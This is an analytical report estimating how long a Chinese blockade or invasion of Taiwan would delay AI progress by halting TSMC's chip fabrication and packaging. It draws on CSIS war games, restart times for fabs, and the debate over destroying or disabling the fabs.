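A blockade would probably disrupt packaging before fabrication, because most of the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators comes from South Korea. Micron makes some in Taiwan, but once the Korean memory already on the island ran out, TSMC could finish far fewer accelerators. It could still make processor dies and store them.

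An American airlift could carry memory and finished accelerators, which would fit on a handful of cargo planes a week, but it could not supply enough fuel. Taiwan uses about 155,000 tons of coal a day, going by the stock figures, while the Western allies aimed to deliver 4,500 tons of supplies a day during the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49. China would have to decide whether to shoot the planes down. If it let them pass, AI companies might lose few chips in the first two months.

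### The 26 war games

Cancian's baseline assumed a complete cutoff. CSIS then ran 26 war games, set in 2028, to see how much cargo would get through if Taiwan and its partners resisted. In these games, normal shipping companies stay away, so Taiwan and the United States collect ships in Japan and send them on the last stretch to Taiwan. Computer models and combat rules determine how many ships arrive and how their cargo affects Taiwan's economy.

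In 21 of the games, CSIS staff played 20 weeks at a fixed level of violence. At the lowest level, China's coast guard and maritime militia board ships without opening fire. At higher levels, China uses submarines and mines, attacks ships openly at sea, or extends its attacks to Taiwan itself and to American and Japanese bases. Taiwan can stay in its own waters or attack the blockading forces. The United States can stay out, fight only in the waters China has closed, or also strike the Chinese mainland.

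| China's actions | Response | Merchant voyages | Taiwan's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards ships | Taiwan stays in its own waters | 13% succeed | Under half from week 9 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan fights alone | Hundreds of ships lost | One-third by week 10 |
| Submarines and mines | US fights in the closed waters | Very few losses | Normal from week 7 |
| Open attacks at sea | US fights in the closed waters | 11% lost | Normal by week 13 |
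| Attacks on Taiwan and bases | US fights in the closed waters | About 9% lost | Zero in week 5, then 10% at most |
| Attacks on Taiwan and bases | US also strikes the mainland | 5% lost | 13% in the worst week, still low in week 20 |

In simulations, Taiwan could defeat the boarding campaign by itself if it used its navy and air force, which sank hundreds of Chinese coast guard and militia vessels within weeks. It couldn't stop the submarine attacks alone. Careful preparation kept its electricity supply at 75% of demand after 20 weeks of these attacks, but more than 1,000 merchant ships were lost.

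American forces got enough fuel through in most of the games they joined. But when Japan kept its ports and bases out of the fight, the Americans couldn't find enough gas tankers for the longer route. In a game with more effective Chinese missiles, the coal ran out and electricity stayed at about 60%. When China bombed the power grid, even plentiful fuel didn't help much, because the damaged system couldn't use it. Strengthening the grid beforehand raised the electricity supply in the worst week from zero to 47%, and the supply recovered completely by week 20. This result assumes that each bomb would do half as much damage and that repairs would go twice as fast.

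In one of the games in which American and Chinese forces fought only at sea, electricity fell to a low of 35% of normal, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Under the model's rules, chip production would then drop to somewhat under half. So American intervention could keep the fabs running, but it would also mean a war between the United States and China.

CSIS counted simulated deaths on ships and aircraft but not on land. When Taiwan fought the submarines alone, 2,256 people died on its side and 206 on China's. In the widest war, 20,529 died on Taiwan's side and 13,515 on China's.

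### How often a blockade became a war

Only the other five games provide evidence about escalation, because their players could choose how far to go. About 50 outside experts took part, including retired generals and admirals. American and Chinese forces fought each other in four of the five games. In two of those, American missiles hit the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hit American bases in the region. The other two led to ceasefire talks or a deal. In the fifth game, the United States refused to escort ships to Taiwan and instead seized Chinese shipping in distant straits such as Malacca.

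The mildest game resulted in about 500 deaths. For the deadliest, Cancian gives 13,000 deaths in one place and figures that add up to about 24,000 in another.

The four-out-of-five result shouldn't be read as a probability, because no one from China took part and CSIS had asked the players to make the most effective moves rather than predict what governments would do. The games also covered only three to five weeks, so they ended before Taiwan's coal ran out. None of the players had to decide what to do when the world's supply of advanced chips was about to stop.

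### Stopping and restarting a fab

TSMC would have warning of the shutdown, because it could work out when the coal would run out, and that warning would help a good deal. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut disrupted a memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for about a month. Samsung had some warning before it shut down its fab in Austin, Texas, during a winter storm in February 2021. Power returned within days, but the fab didn't return to normal until the end of March, and the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers.

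Restarting a fab begins with the building, which needs filtered air, a constant temperature and extremely pure water. If these systems stop, dust settles on the machines and bacteria can grow in the water pipes, so workers have to clean and test everything first. Then they pump the air out of the vacuum chambers, heat the furnaces and realign the lithography machines. Engineers run test wafers through each machine before using it for production. After months idle, many pumps and seals would need replacing, some by technicians from abroad.

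The restart would be quicker if the fab could keep its ventilation and water running throughout. But such systems use roughly half of a fab's electricity. In the CSIS model, chip and electronics makers get only 8% of their usual electricity when the island's supply falls to 20% of normal, which is probably too little to keep these systems running.

The half-finished wafers are a separate problem. A wafer spends three to four months in an advanced fab and goes through more than a thousand steps. Some steps must follow each other within hours, because exposed materials react with air and moisture. A sudden stop ruins many of the wafers waiting between such steps. With a few weeks' notice, TSMC could stop starting new wafers, finish some of those already in production, and bring the rest to a point where a protective layer covers the circuits. It could then store these unfinished wafers in sealed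 boxes filled with nitrogen. It is hard to know whether they would still be usable half a year later, because fabs normally have no reason to keep them that long.

No leading-edge fab seems to have stood idle for months and then restarted. Bloomberg's expectation that exports would take months to resume is plausible, but it is a judgment with no close precedent to support it.

### The delay from three, six and twelve months

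Suppose the fabs run for the first eight weeks of the blockade, but packaging stops immediately because Korean memory no longer arrives. TSMC would then have eight weeks' worth of new dies in storage, plus about ten weeks' worth that were already waiting for packaging and testing. Suppose also that the fabs need six weeks to restart after the blockade ends.

If the half-finished wafers survive, the stored dies can easily supply the packaging lines until the fabs are working again. The only extra loss is the time it takes to restart packaging, perhaps a month.

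If the wafers are ruined, TSMC has to start again with bare silicon. Six weeks of restarting, 15 weeks of fabrication and ten weeks of packaging and testing add up to 31 weeks before the first new accelerators ship. After the blockade, the stored dies would supply exports for 18 of those weeks, leaving 13 weeks with nothing to ship.

The table adds these one or three months to the length of the blockade. It uses the same growth rates and learning curve as for the quarantine.

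| Length of blockade | Delay without restart time | Delay if wafers survive | Delay if wafers are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 months | 2.5 months | 4.0 months |
| 6 months | 4.0 months | 4.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 12 months | 8.7 months | 9.5 months | 11.2 months |

Leading AI companies could shorten each of these delays by about two months by taking enough capacity from other users to increase their computing power by half, but they would struggle to do that during a three-month blockade. If the fabs stopped on the first day and lost their wafers, a three-month blockade would cause a longer delay of five and a half months, because there would be no new dies to fill the gap.

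TSMC could make up little of the lost time later, because its full packaging lines couldn't package both the backlog of stored dies and all the new ones.

Length matters more in a full blockade than in any other scenario because the fabs are intact but depend on stocks that run out. An eight-week blockade would delay AI progress by little more than a month if the fabs kept running. Two more weeks could raise the delay to three and a half months, since the coal would be gone and the half-finished wafers might be lost. In a short quarantine, an extra two weeks would add only about a week to the delay. If missiles had destroyed the fabs on the first day, it would matter much less when the ports reopened.

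### A deal that gives China access to chips

A blockade could also end in a settlement. In the CSIS games, players considered concessions ranging from bilateral talks to giving up Taiwan's offshore islands. One game ended with China and Japan agreeing to escort ships to Taiwan together. In another, China demanded that Taiwan's president resign and American forces leave the island. When Taiwanese citizens played for Taiwan, they refused to discuss any concessions.

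None of these deals involved chips, but China would have good reason to ask for them. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced chips for AI. China also buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, which its factories need.

China might even keep this trade going during the blockade. It supplies 37% of Taiwan's imports other than energy, and Cancian lets trade across the strait continue in the milder games. The Union did something similar in the American Civil War, when it blockaded the South but let it ship cotton to northern textile mills. Such an exception would keep some materials flowing to TSMC while the blockade cut off its American customers.

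If a settlement gave China a fifth of the accelerators that TSMC makes, China would get computing power equal to 3.8 million H100s a year, at the production rate of the year to mid-2026. ChinaTalk's rough estimate of everything China had installed is 2.8 million. American companies would end up with about a fifth less computing power than otherwise, which would delay them by one to two months. Holding out for twelve months instead of settling after three would delay them by five to nine months, by the estimates above. Sharing the chips would therefore slow frontier AI less than a long blockade would, but it would do much more to narrow the gap between American and Chinese companies.

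China couldn't use its share immediately. Nvidia's designs are American, and Chinese designers would have to adapt their own designs to TSMC's processes. They would also need high-bandwidth memory, whose sale to China the United States restricts.

Washington's response could matter more than how the two sides divided the chips. Bloomberg Economics suggests that if China took control of Taiwan's chip industry after unification, the United States might extend its export controls to the island. It might do something similar after a settlement that fell short of unification. TSMC relies on American and Dutch machines and on their makers for parts and repairs, so strict controls would gradually reduce its output. That would also hurt American AI companies, which have no other supplier on this scale. The American government would therefore have a strong reason to restrict only TSMC's sales to China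 and to keep allowing exports of parts to TSMC.

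## An invasion that is decided within months

An invasion could shut down Taiwan's fabs within days, because bombing would disrupt the power supply long before the coal ran out. It might also end sooner than a blockade. But AI companies would have to wait until fuel could reach the fabs again and chips could leave the island, which could be long after one side had won. Most public evidence about the fighting comes from war games.

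### The CSIS invasion games

In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a CSIS study, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion in 2026, each with different assumptions. Each begins with a bombardment that destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. Chinese warships then surround the island while tens of thousands of soldiers cross the strait in landing ships and civilian ferries. The rules for how quickly the soldiers can land are based on past operations, including Normandy and Okinawa.

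Three runs used the assumptions that Cancian and colleagues considered most likely. In two of them, the Chinese troops on the island ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third, they captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it, and their position was hopeless after three weeks. China lost at least 90% of its landing fleet in all three runs.

Another 19 runs were more favorable to China, but it won only two of them. In one, Taiwan fought alone, and Chinese tanks reached the presidential palace after ten weeks. In the other, Japan stayed neutral and American bombers couldn't contribute effectively. Most of the remaining runs had no clear winner when play stopped after two to five weeks.

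The study concludes that China would probably fail if four conditions are met. Taiwan's army has to fight. American forces have to join within days, be able to use their bases in Japan, and have enough long-range missiles to sink ships from beyond the reach of Chinese air defenses.

The table gives average losses, though the study's text and tables differ slightly on some of them:

| Assumptions | Fighting simulated | American losses | Japanese losses | Chinese losses |
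|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 14 days | 270 aircraft, 17 ships | 112 aircraft, 26 ships | 155 aircraft, 138 ships |
| Favorable to China | 21 days | 484 aircraft, 14 ships | 161 aircraft, 14 ships | 327 aircraft, 113 ships |
| Favorable to the US | 7 days | 200 aircraft, 8 ships | 90 aircraft, 16 ships | 18 aircraft, 129 ships |
| Taiwan fights alone | 70 days | None | None | 240 aircraft, 34 ships |

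Two American aircraft carriers sank in each of the three most likely runs. Chinese missiles destroyed most of the American and Japanese aircraft on the ground, at a few crowded bases. In those runs, China averaged about 7,000 casualties on land and lost another 15,000 soldiers at sea, while more than 30,000 were stranded in Taiwan. Cancian and colleagues expect American casualties in three weeks to be about half of those in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. When Taiwan fought alone, the longer ground war caused about 70,000 Chinese and 85,000 Taiwanese casualties.

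### Other games and the newest results

Other war games from the same period also ended badly for China or without a winner. In January 2023 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, ran one in which Japan, Taiwan and the United States fought together. The invasion failed after two weeks and China lost 156 warships, Taipei Times (2023) reported. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier run a game set in 2027 in which neither side won quickly, according to CNAS (2022).

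The newest results are worse for the United States. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, ran a computer model of the war thousands of times. The model tracks how losses of aircraft, ships, ammunition and fuel add up until a force can no longer operate. American forces reached that point in less than half the time China's did, according to Fox News' *Trump admin sought redactions on key China war game report*. The American government asked Heritage to black out parts of the report, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

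The Mitchell Institute is also pessimistic, but it belongs to an association that promotes the US Air Force and so has an interest in a larger air force. It concluded from a simulation that an air force modernized on current plans couldn't reliably prevent an invasion at any time up to 2035, according to PerspectivesMed's *Confrontation sino-américaine*. In the same article, Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, says the short-term trends look worrying for China. In 2026 American forces showed their superiority in Venezuela and Iran, where air defenses used Chinese and Russian equipment.

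China's landing forces have improved since the CSIS study too. In an exercise that began in August 2025, they landed at three sites at once, spread over about 220 miles of coast, roughly the distance between the northern and southern ends of Taiwan. The Maritime Executive's *China's Naval Drills Show Growing Focus on Capturing Taiwan* (2026) reports that American analysts called this a shift from generic training to rehearsals for Taiwan. In the CSIS games, the number of troops China could land in the first days greatly affected how long the fighting lasted.

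Nobody has shown that the CSIS result no longer holds, but it dates from 2023 and the forces involved have changed since then. The newer studies make a quick Chinese defeat look less certain without making a quick Chinese victory likely, because American forces may sink much of the landing fleet before they become unable to continue fighting.

### Why a short game doesn't mean a short war

Most of the CSIS games covered about three weeks because their designers chose to study the opening, when the air and sea battles are most intense. Cancian and colleagues say that a full campaign would generally take months and that the heaviest ground fighting would come after the period they simulated. They scored a run as a Chinese defeat once most of the landing fleet was gone and the troops ashore couldn't bring in enough supplies, even though those troops hadn't surrendered. The 14-day average in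 the most likely runs is therefore the time until the outcome looked clear, not the length of the war.

War games tend to examine the first days or weeks of a conflict and seldom what would happen after a failed Chinese invasion, according to Foreign Policy's *A Failed Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Would Be Disastrous for Xi Jinping* (2026). Cancian's blockade games can't fill this gap, because the longer ones kept the violence at a fixed level.

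Wargames are good at showing how quickly forces wear out and which assumptions change the result, but much less useful for predicting when a government would accept defeat. A player who loses the landing fleet does not have to explain the loss to an army and a public, as China's leaders would. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick of CNAS discussed what an April 2023 exercise with members of Congress implied for a long war, but put more emphasis on other findings in which they had more confidence. Later that year, CNAS (2023) urged American planners to prepare for what comes after a successful defense and to study the different ways a war could become long.

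Both sides' military plans also suggest that the war could continue beyond the period the games cover. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) summarizes an assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. The institute expects China to aim for victory in three days, before American forces can intervene. The United States would try to prolong the fighting for weeks, because the invasion becomes harder to sustain over time. A Chinese foothold on the island would probably strengthen Taiwanese resistance. Nothing in the games shows that China would give up if it failed to win quickly.

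### Missile stocks

Both sides would use up their best missiles within weeks. In each of the three most likely CSIS runs, the United States fired its entire stock of about 450 LRASMs, stealthy cruise missiles designed to hit ships, in the first week. It also had about 3,650 JASSM-ERs, a related missile designed for targets on land. Public sources don't make clear whether the JASSM-ER can hit a moving ship. Cancian and colleagues assumed in the most likely runs that it could, to a limited extent. In three more games, they changed only this assumption and said it couldn't. China lost decisively in one, and the other two ended in a stalemate that favored Taiwan. The length of a war might therefore depend on whether the JASSM-ER can hit moving ships.

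China also ran low on missiles. In the stalemates, it had fired all its ground-launched conventional ballistic missiles and two-thirds of its long-range cruise missiles by the end of play. In the two runs most favorable to the United States, it used up all its long-range missiles in only about a week of fighting.

The war with Iran has since reduced American missile stocks. By April 2026 the United States had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and between 1,500 and 2,000 air-defense missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Complicates Contingency Plans to Defend Taiwan, Some U.S. Officials Say*. These figures predate the renewed fighting in July. Some officials thought that replacing all the missiles could take up to six years and that the United States couldn't fully carry out its plans for defending Taiwan in the meantime. Others thought that heavy investment and cheaper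 weapons could shorten that time. The White House and the Pentagon rejected the report's conclusion, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that he didn't think deterrence of China had been seriously weakened. It would have been hard for them to say otherwise in public.

Air-defense missiles protect bases and ships, so a shortage would probably increase American losses in Japan and Guam. It might also make an American president hesitate. In CSIS runs where American forces joined the fighting only after two weeks, China landed many more troops, which made a stalemate more likely.

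A war could end once weapons stocks ran out if neither side could still attack effectively. But armies can also keep fighting with simpler weapons while factories replenish the stocks. Britain ran short of artillery shells in the spring of 1915, and the First World War lasted another three and a half years. In the Heritage model, the first 30 to 60 days determine the outcome, according to Fox News, but a side that is bound to lose can keep the ports closed for a long time before it is defeated.

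### The German Marshall Fund's "major war"

The "major war" that Greitens and colleagues examine opens with Chinese missile strikes on Taiwan's military and on American forces in Japan and Guam. Chinese troops land but run short of supplies and reinforcements because Taiwanese and American forces attack Chinese ships and aircraft in the strait. The troops withdraw after several months, by which time China has lost about 100,000 people. Taiwan loses about 50,000 soldiers and 50,000 civilians, the United States 6,000 people and Japan 1,500. China keeps Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of small Taiwanese islands near its coast.

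As in the "minor conflict", the report assumes the ending, so the scenario isn't evidence of how long an invasion would last. The report is also inconsistent about the 100,000 Chinese losses. In the introduction, the losses could include prisoners and wounded. In his chapter on the military, Joel Wuthnow counts all 100,000 as killed and adds several hundred thousand wounded, captured or missing. Together these make up at least half of China's active ground troops.

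Even the lower reading implies a much larger invasion than the CSIS study projects if American forces intervene. China landed an average of about 37,000 combat troops in the most likely CSIS runs and 60,000 in those that favored China. To lose 100,000 people, it would have to land far more soldiers or lose them at sea. That would be possible only if much of the landing fleet survived longer than it did in most of the games, which fits a war of several months.

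Wuthnow thinks that after withdrawing, China would need two or three years to rebuild the ships and aircraft for another landing, but could still bombard or blockade Taiwan. So China could keep interfering with Taiwan's exports even after losing the battle for the island. He also considers a milder scenario, a blockade with missile strikes, in which the threat of interception alone might keep most commercial planes away. Finished accelerators would normally leave Taiwan on those planes.

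### How far the fighting spreads

An accelerator needs every one of its parts, so losing a second supplier adds to the delay only if that supplier takes longer to recover than Taiwan does. The table shows what AI companies would lose as the war spread:

| Where the fighting reaches | Further accelerator inputs lost |
|---|---|
| Taiwan and the surrounding seas | Nearly all processors and advanced packaging, plus Micron's Taiwanese memory and servers assembled on the island |
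| Guam | None |
| American and Japanese bases in Japan | Few, unless nearby factories or ports have to close |
| Japanese ports and shipping | Photoresist and other materials for fabs around the world |
| South Korean ports and shipping | Most high-bandwidth memory |

Guam is an American island about 2,700 km from Taiwan, with a major air base. China attacked it in each of the three most likely CSIS runs. Attacking American territory would make the war more dangerous, but it wouldn't harm AI companies any further, because Guam has no chip industry.

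Japan is harder to judge. China struck Japanese bases in two of the three most likely runs and in all the ordinary runs that favored China. In the most likely runs, the strikes reached airfields across the country. But China needed its missiles for the runways and aircraft that threatened its landing fleet, so it would have few to spare for chemical plants. The 500 Japanese civilian deaths in the "major war" also suggest limited damage outside the bases. Japanese factories would more likely suffer from closed ports, power cuts and shipowners afraid to send their ships than from direct hits.

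Most of what Japan supplies would be of little use to AI while TSMC's plants in Taiwan were shut. The exception is material for TSMC's fabs in Arizona, which could keep making 4 nm processor dies during the war and store them until packaging in Taiwan resumed. Without Japanese photoresist, the Arizona fabs would eventually have to stop too, and TSMC would have fewer dies to package when the war ended.

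South Korea would be the most serious addition to the fighting, but it is less likely than Japan to join. Cancian and colleagues expect it to play some role at most and call Japan the linchpin. Ships from South Korea to America can pass north of Japan, far from Taiwan, and memory chips are light enough to send by air. Bloomberg's war scenario nevertheless assumes that South Korean ports lose some capacity.

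A wider war could still be better for AI than a narrow one. In the CSIS games, Taiwan lost when it fought alone. China also won when Japan kept American aircraft off its bases and American bombers were ineffective. Attacks on Japan are therefore part of a Chinese defeat, the outcome most likely to bring Taiwanese chips back to American companies soon. This doesn't apply to South Korea, whose bases weren't decisive in any of the games.

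The same is true of Chinese territory. American forces never struck the Chinese mainland in the three most likely runs, though they did in half the runs that favored China. Cancian and colleagues advise against relying on such strikes, because a president might forbid them for fear of nuclear escalation. According to Dobell, the London institute thinks they might slow an invasion but not defeat it. Strikes on the mainland would also give China a reason to hit targets in the United States, where most of the installed accelerators are.

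### The delay if the fabs survive

A war that left the fabs intact would delay AI in much the same way as a blockade, except that the fabs would stop sooner. Suppose they stop on the first day, and fuel, materials and finished chips can move again within a year. TSMC would then have only the ten weeks' worth of dies that were already waiting for packaging and testing, instead of the 18 weeks' worth it would have after a blockade. The table uses the same growth rates and restart times as for the blockade:

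| Time from the first attack until trade resumes | Delay if half-finished wafers survive | Delay if they are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 5.4 months |
| 6 months | 4.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 9 months | 7.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 12 months | 9.5 months | 12.7 months |

Whether the wafers survived would depend partly on how much warning TSMC had. China would need weeks to gather its troops and ferries, and satellites would detect them. TSMC could use that time to bring wafers to a safe stage, but stopping production would cost it billions of dollars, and the buildup might be another exercise. It would probably keep working until the attack looked certain.

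Three months is optimistic even if the battle ends in three weeks. The CSIS games leave Taiwan without electricity and basic services, and the fabs can't restart until workers have repaired the grid and gas and coal ships are arriving regularly. Those ships would have to sail through waters that might be mined. Shipping can also be slow to recover, as in the Strait of Hormuz, where traffic was still far below normal more than eight months after the first attacks. Accelerators could leave by air as soon as it was safe to fly, but that would help only until the stored dies ran out.

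If an invasion fails fairly quickly, six months seems a reasonable guess for the time before trade resumes, which would delay AI progress by about five to eight months. As in a blockade, the leading AI companies could reduce this delay by around two months if they took over computing power from other users. Each further month without trade would add roughly three-quarters of a month to the delay.

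A wider war would change these figures only if another supplier recovered later than Taiwan. If the wafers survived a six-month war but Korean memory took three months longer to return, the delay would grow from 4.7 to 7.1 months. If the wafers were lost, late memory would matter much less, because TSMC would have few new dies to package in those months.

These estimates also assume that American companies can still buy from TSMC. If China won, American AI companies might receive no chips from TSMC even if the fabs were undamaged and the ports were open within three months.

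## Taiwan's chip factories destroyed, disabled or seized

If an invasion failed and Taiwan's fabs survived it, AI progress would fall behind by about five to eight months. An invasion that cost American companies the fabs themselves could end on the same day and delay AI by a year and a half or more. The companies could lose the fabs in four ways:

| Fate of the fabs | Who might want it | What would be left |
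|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage | Nobody | Anything from some spoiled wafers to burned-out buildings |
| Deliberate destruction | Some American strategists | Nothing usable |
| Disabling | American and Dutch officials, TSMC's management | Sound buildings full of machines that don't run |
| Capture in working order | China | Fabs that could supply China, if China can run them |

### Collateral damage and two earthquakes

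TSMC founder Morris Chang told *60 Minutes* that a war would destroy the company along with everything else, according to the Taiwanese site yam News. Taiwan's economy ministry expects that even undamaged fabs would stop soon after a war began, because they would lack foreign materials and steady electricity.

Nobody seems to have bombed a leading-edge fab, so the closest measured evidence comes from earthquakes. On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake shook Taiwan. TSMC evacuated some plants and stopped production there, but it told Fortune (2024) that 70% of its machines had recovered within 10 hours. Chen and Lin reported in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES Asia that the figure was over 80% in newer fabs. TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reported that all the fabs were back to normal within three days. The loss after insurance was about $92 million.

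The earthquake of January 21, 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but its center was much closer to TSMC's fabs in Tainan, and strong aftershocks followed. TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage and normal power and water, though it had to scrap some wafers in production. In its annual report, TSMC put the loss after insurance at NT$5.3 billion, or about half a day's sales at the January 2025 rate, compared with NT$3 billion for the earlier earthquake.

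Fabs evidently withstand shaking well. A bomb that landed some distance from one might do no more harm than these earthquakes, provided the electricity stayed on, as it did both times. Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* cites industry insiders who say that lithography machines take longer to recalibrate than other equipment because TSMC needs its suppliers' specialized tools. TSMC's foreign suppliers could send help after the earthquakes, but during a war their engineers might be unable or unwilling to come. Neither earthquake broke the most valuable machines, so the three-day recovery doesn't show how long repairs would take after a direct hit.

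AI companies depend on relatively few of TSMC's fabs. The leading accelerators use its 3 nm and 5 nm processes, and much of that production is in Tainan, whose port Chinese troops captured in one of the CSIS invasion wargames. Heavy fighting there would do more harm to AI progress than the same fighting around TSMC's older fabs.

### The "Broken Nest" proposal

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) makes the best-known case for deliberately destroying the fabs. It appeared in the journal of the US Army War College and was the college's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

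McKinney and Harris believe that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with contacts in the navy told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. They argue that if the United States can't count on stopping an invasion, it should make Taiwan not worth conquering, without threatening a war between nuclear powers.

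McKinney and Harris therefore propose that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, so losing the fabs would stop its high-tech industries in the middle of a war and hurt them for years afterwards. To make the threat believable, they suggest an automatic mechanism that would start once Taiwan confirmed an invasion. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to TSMC's engineers and prepare a ban on chip exports to China. Taiwan would also announce plans to fire missiles at China's fabs. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden as a precedent, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded.

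Under the proposal, the United States would also reassure China by saying clearly that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that China could tolerate the status quo. McKinney and Harris concede that no single punishment would be enough and that China might not believe the threats.

Eric Chan of the US Air Force replied that losing the chip industry would matter little to China compared with everything else it would lose in a war. Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, a podcast from the same college, agrees. China exports more than $600 billion a year to the United States and Japan alone, nearly 5% of its economy, and would probably lose that trade anyway. Cliff adds that unification matters to China's leaders mainly as a symbol, so outsiders can't calculate how much loss would deter them. He still thinks that adding to the losses helps a little. The Council on Foreign Relations'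 *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* goes further, arguing that China would want Taiwan just as much if Taiwan were a poor farming island.

Chan and Cliff may underrate the chips' importance. A confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce China's economic output by 16% and America's by 11%, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. But a war would stop chip supplies for months even if the fabs survived, so the threat to destroy them adds only the losses of later years. Leaders who had already decided to fight might not give those losses much weight.

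Taiwan also has little reason to carry out the threat. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's own forces need chips for missiles. An embargo on chips for China would put pressure on Beijing without cutting off that supply. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, think that if Washington advised Taiwan to destroy its fabs, the Taiwanese might conclude that little military help was coming. The United States would have less reason to retake the island if the fabs were gone.

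The automatic mechanism would be the most damaging part of the plan for AI companies. China won only two of the 24 CSIS invasion games, but a mechanism triggered at the start of an invasion would destroy the fabs in all 24.

### American statements and Taiwan's answers

According to Taiwan News, Bloomberg quoted an unnamed official in October 2022 about a White House contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and, in the worst case, destroy its plants. No US administration has announced a policy of destroying the fabs.

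The most prominent named source is Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. He warned that if China took the fabs intact, it would have a stronger monopoly over chips than the oil cartel OPEC has over oil, and said he didn't think the United States would ever allow that (Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*). In March 2023 he compared destroying the fabs to Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet, which killed more than 1,000 sailors of a recent ally. Asked whether the fabs would really be gone, he answered, "I can't imagine they'd be intact." Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023) notes that he didn't explicitly say there was a plan to destroy them. yam News reported that he later insisted several times that only China would destroy TSMC.

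Elbridge Colby wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China have TSMC untouched and that the decision wasn't Taiwan's alone. In 2024 he called disabling or destroying the company "table stakes" if China was taking over the island. He was a private citizen at the time and has since become the Pentagon's head of policy. His posts don't commit the government to anything, but they make it harder to dismiss disabling or destroying TSMC as a purely theoretical option.

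Press reports can make such remarks sound firmer than they were. In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, mentioned a threat to "blow up TSMC" as one idea for deterring China, and a Chinese television program posted a short clip of the remark. In the full video, Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Her figure matches Rhodium Group's total for a blockade, which measured economic activity at risk. Moulton replied that he wasn't promoting the idea but that American policymakers were actively debating it, according to Taipei Times' *Edited video contorts US official's TSMC comments* (2023).

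Taiwan's government has rejected the idea each time. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, then head of its National Security Bureau, said there was no plan to destroy the fabs or evacuate the engineers. He said none was needed, because TSMC couldn't produce anything without foreign suppliers, even if China owned it. After Moulton's remark, the defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces wouldn't tolerate anyone bombing a facility in Taiwan (Taiwan News, May 2023). The foreign minister, Joseph Wu, blamed Chinese information warfare for reports that many Americans supported bombing TSMC. Hioe (2023) pointed out in the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom* that an American strike would be an act of war against Taiwan.

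Beijing has exploited the debate. In early 2023 Chinese state media and the foreign minister accused Washington of a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Two years later, after Colby's nomination, a government spokesman said that some Americans saw TSMC as meat on a chopping block (Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'*). The Council on Foreign Relations fears that such talk weakens the Taiwanese public's will to resist and so makes a Chinese conquest more likely.

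### Switching the machines off

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines if China invades Taiwan (Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024)). American officials had privately raised the danger of an attack with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. ASML then assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely, and the Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion. The companies and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, according to TechCentral's version of the story.

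Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had hinted at something similar on CNN, saying that nobody could control TSMC by force and that an invasion would make its factories inoperable. He may have meant a deliberate shutdown or only the loss of foreign support. Chen had said in 2022 that losing foreign support would make the factories inoperable, which implies that Taiwan doesn't need a switch.

How much disabling ASML's machines would affect AI depends on whether the company could reverse it, which is unclear from public reports. If it could, and Chinese troops withdrew, ASML's engineers might have the machines running again within months, so the delay would be closer to that for intact fabs than for ruined ones. If China kept the island, American AI companies would be no better off than if the fabs had been destroyed. The reported shutoff covers only EUV machines, so it wouldn't stop China from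 using older equipment.

### Why a captured fab might not run

O'Brien's comparison with OPEC works only if whoever holds the fabs controls their output. An oil well can produce for years with fairly simple equipment, but a fab needs constant help from abroad.

EUV machines need so much upkeep that they soon stop working without spare parts from ASML, Bloomberg's sources said. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Washington could forbid three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, to support captured fabs. These companies make equipment that deposits extremely thin layers of material or detects tiny defects. The fabs also need very pure chemicals and gases, including photoresist from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware.

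A captured fab would also depend on foreign software and chip designs. Its machines need software updates from their makers, and chip designers mostly use American programs to turn a circuit into a layout that a fab can print. China would have some designs of its own, but Nvidia probably wouldn't adapt its next accelerator to the fab.

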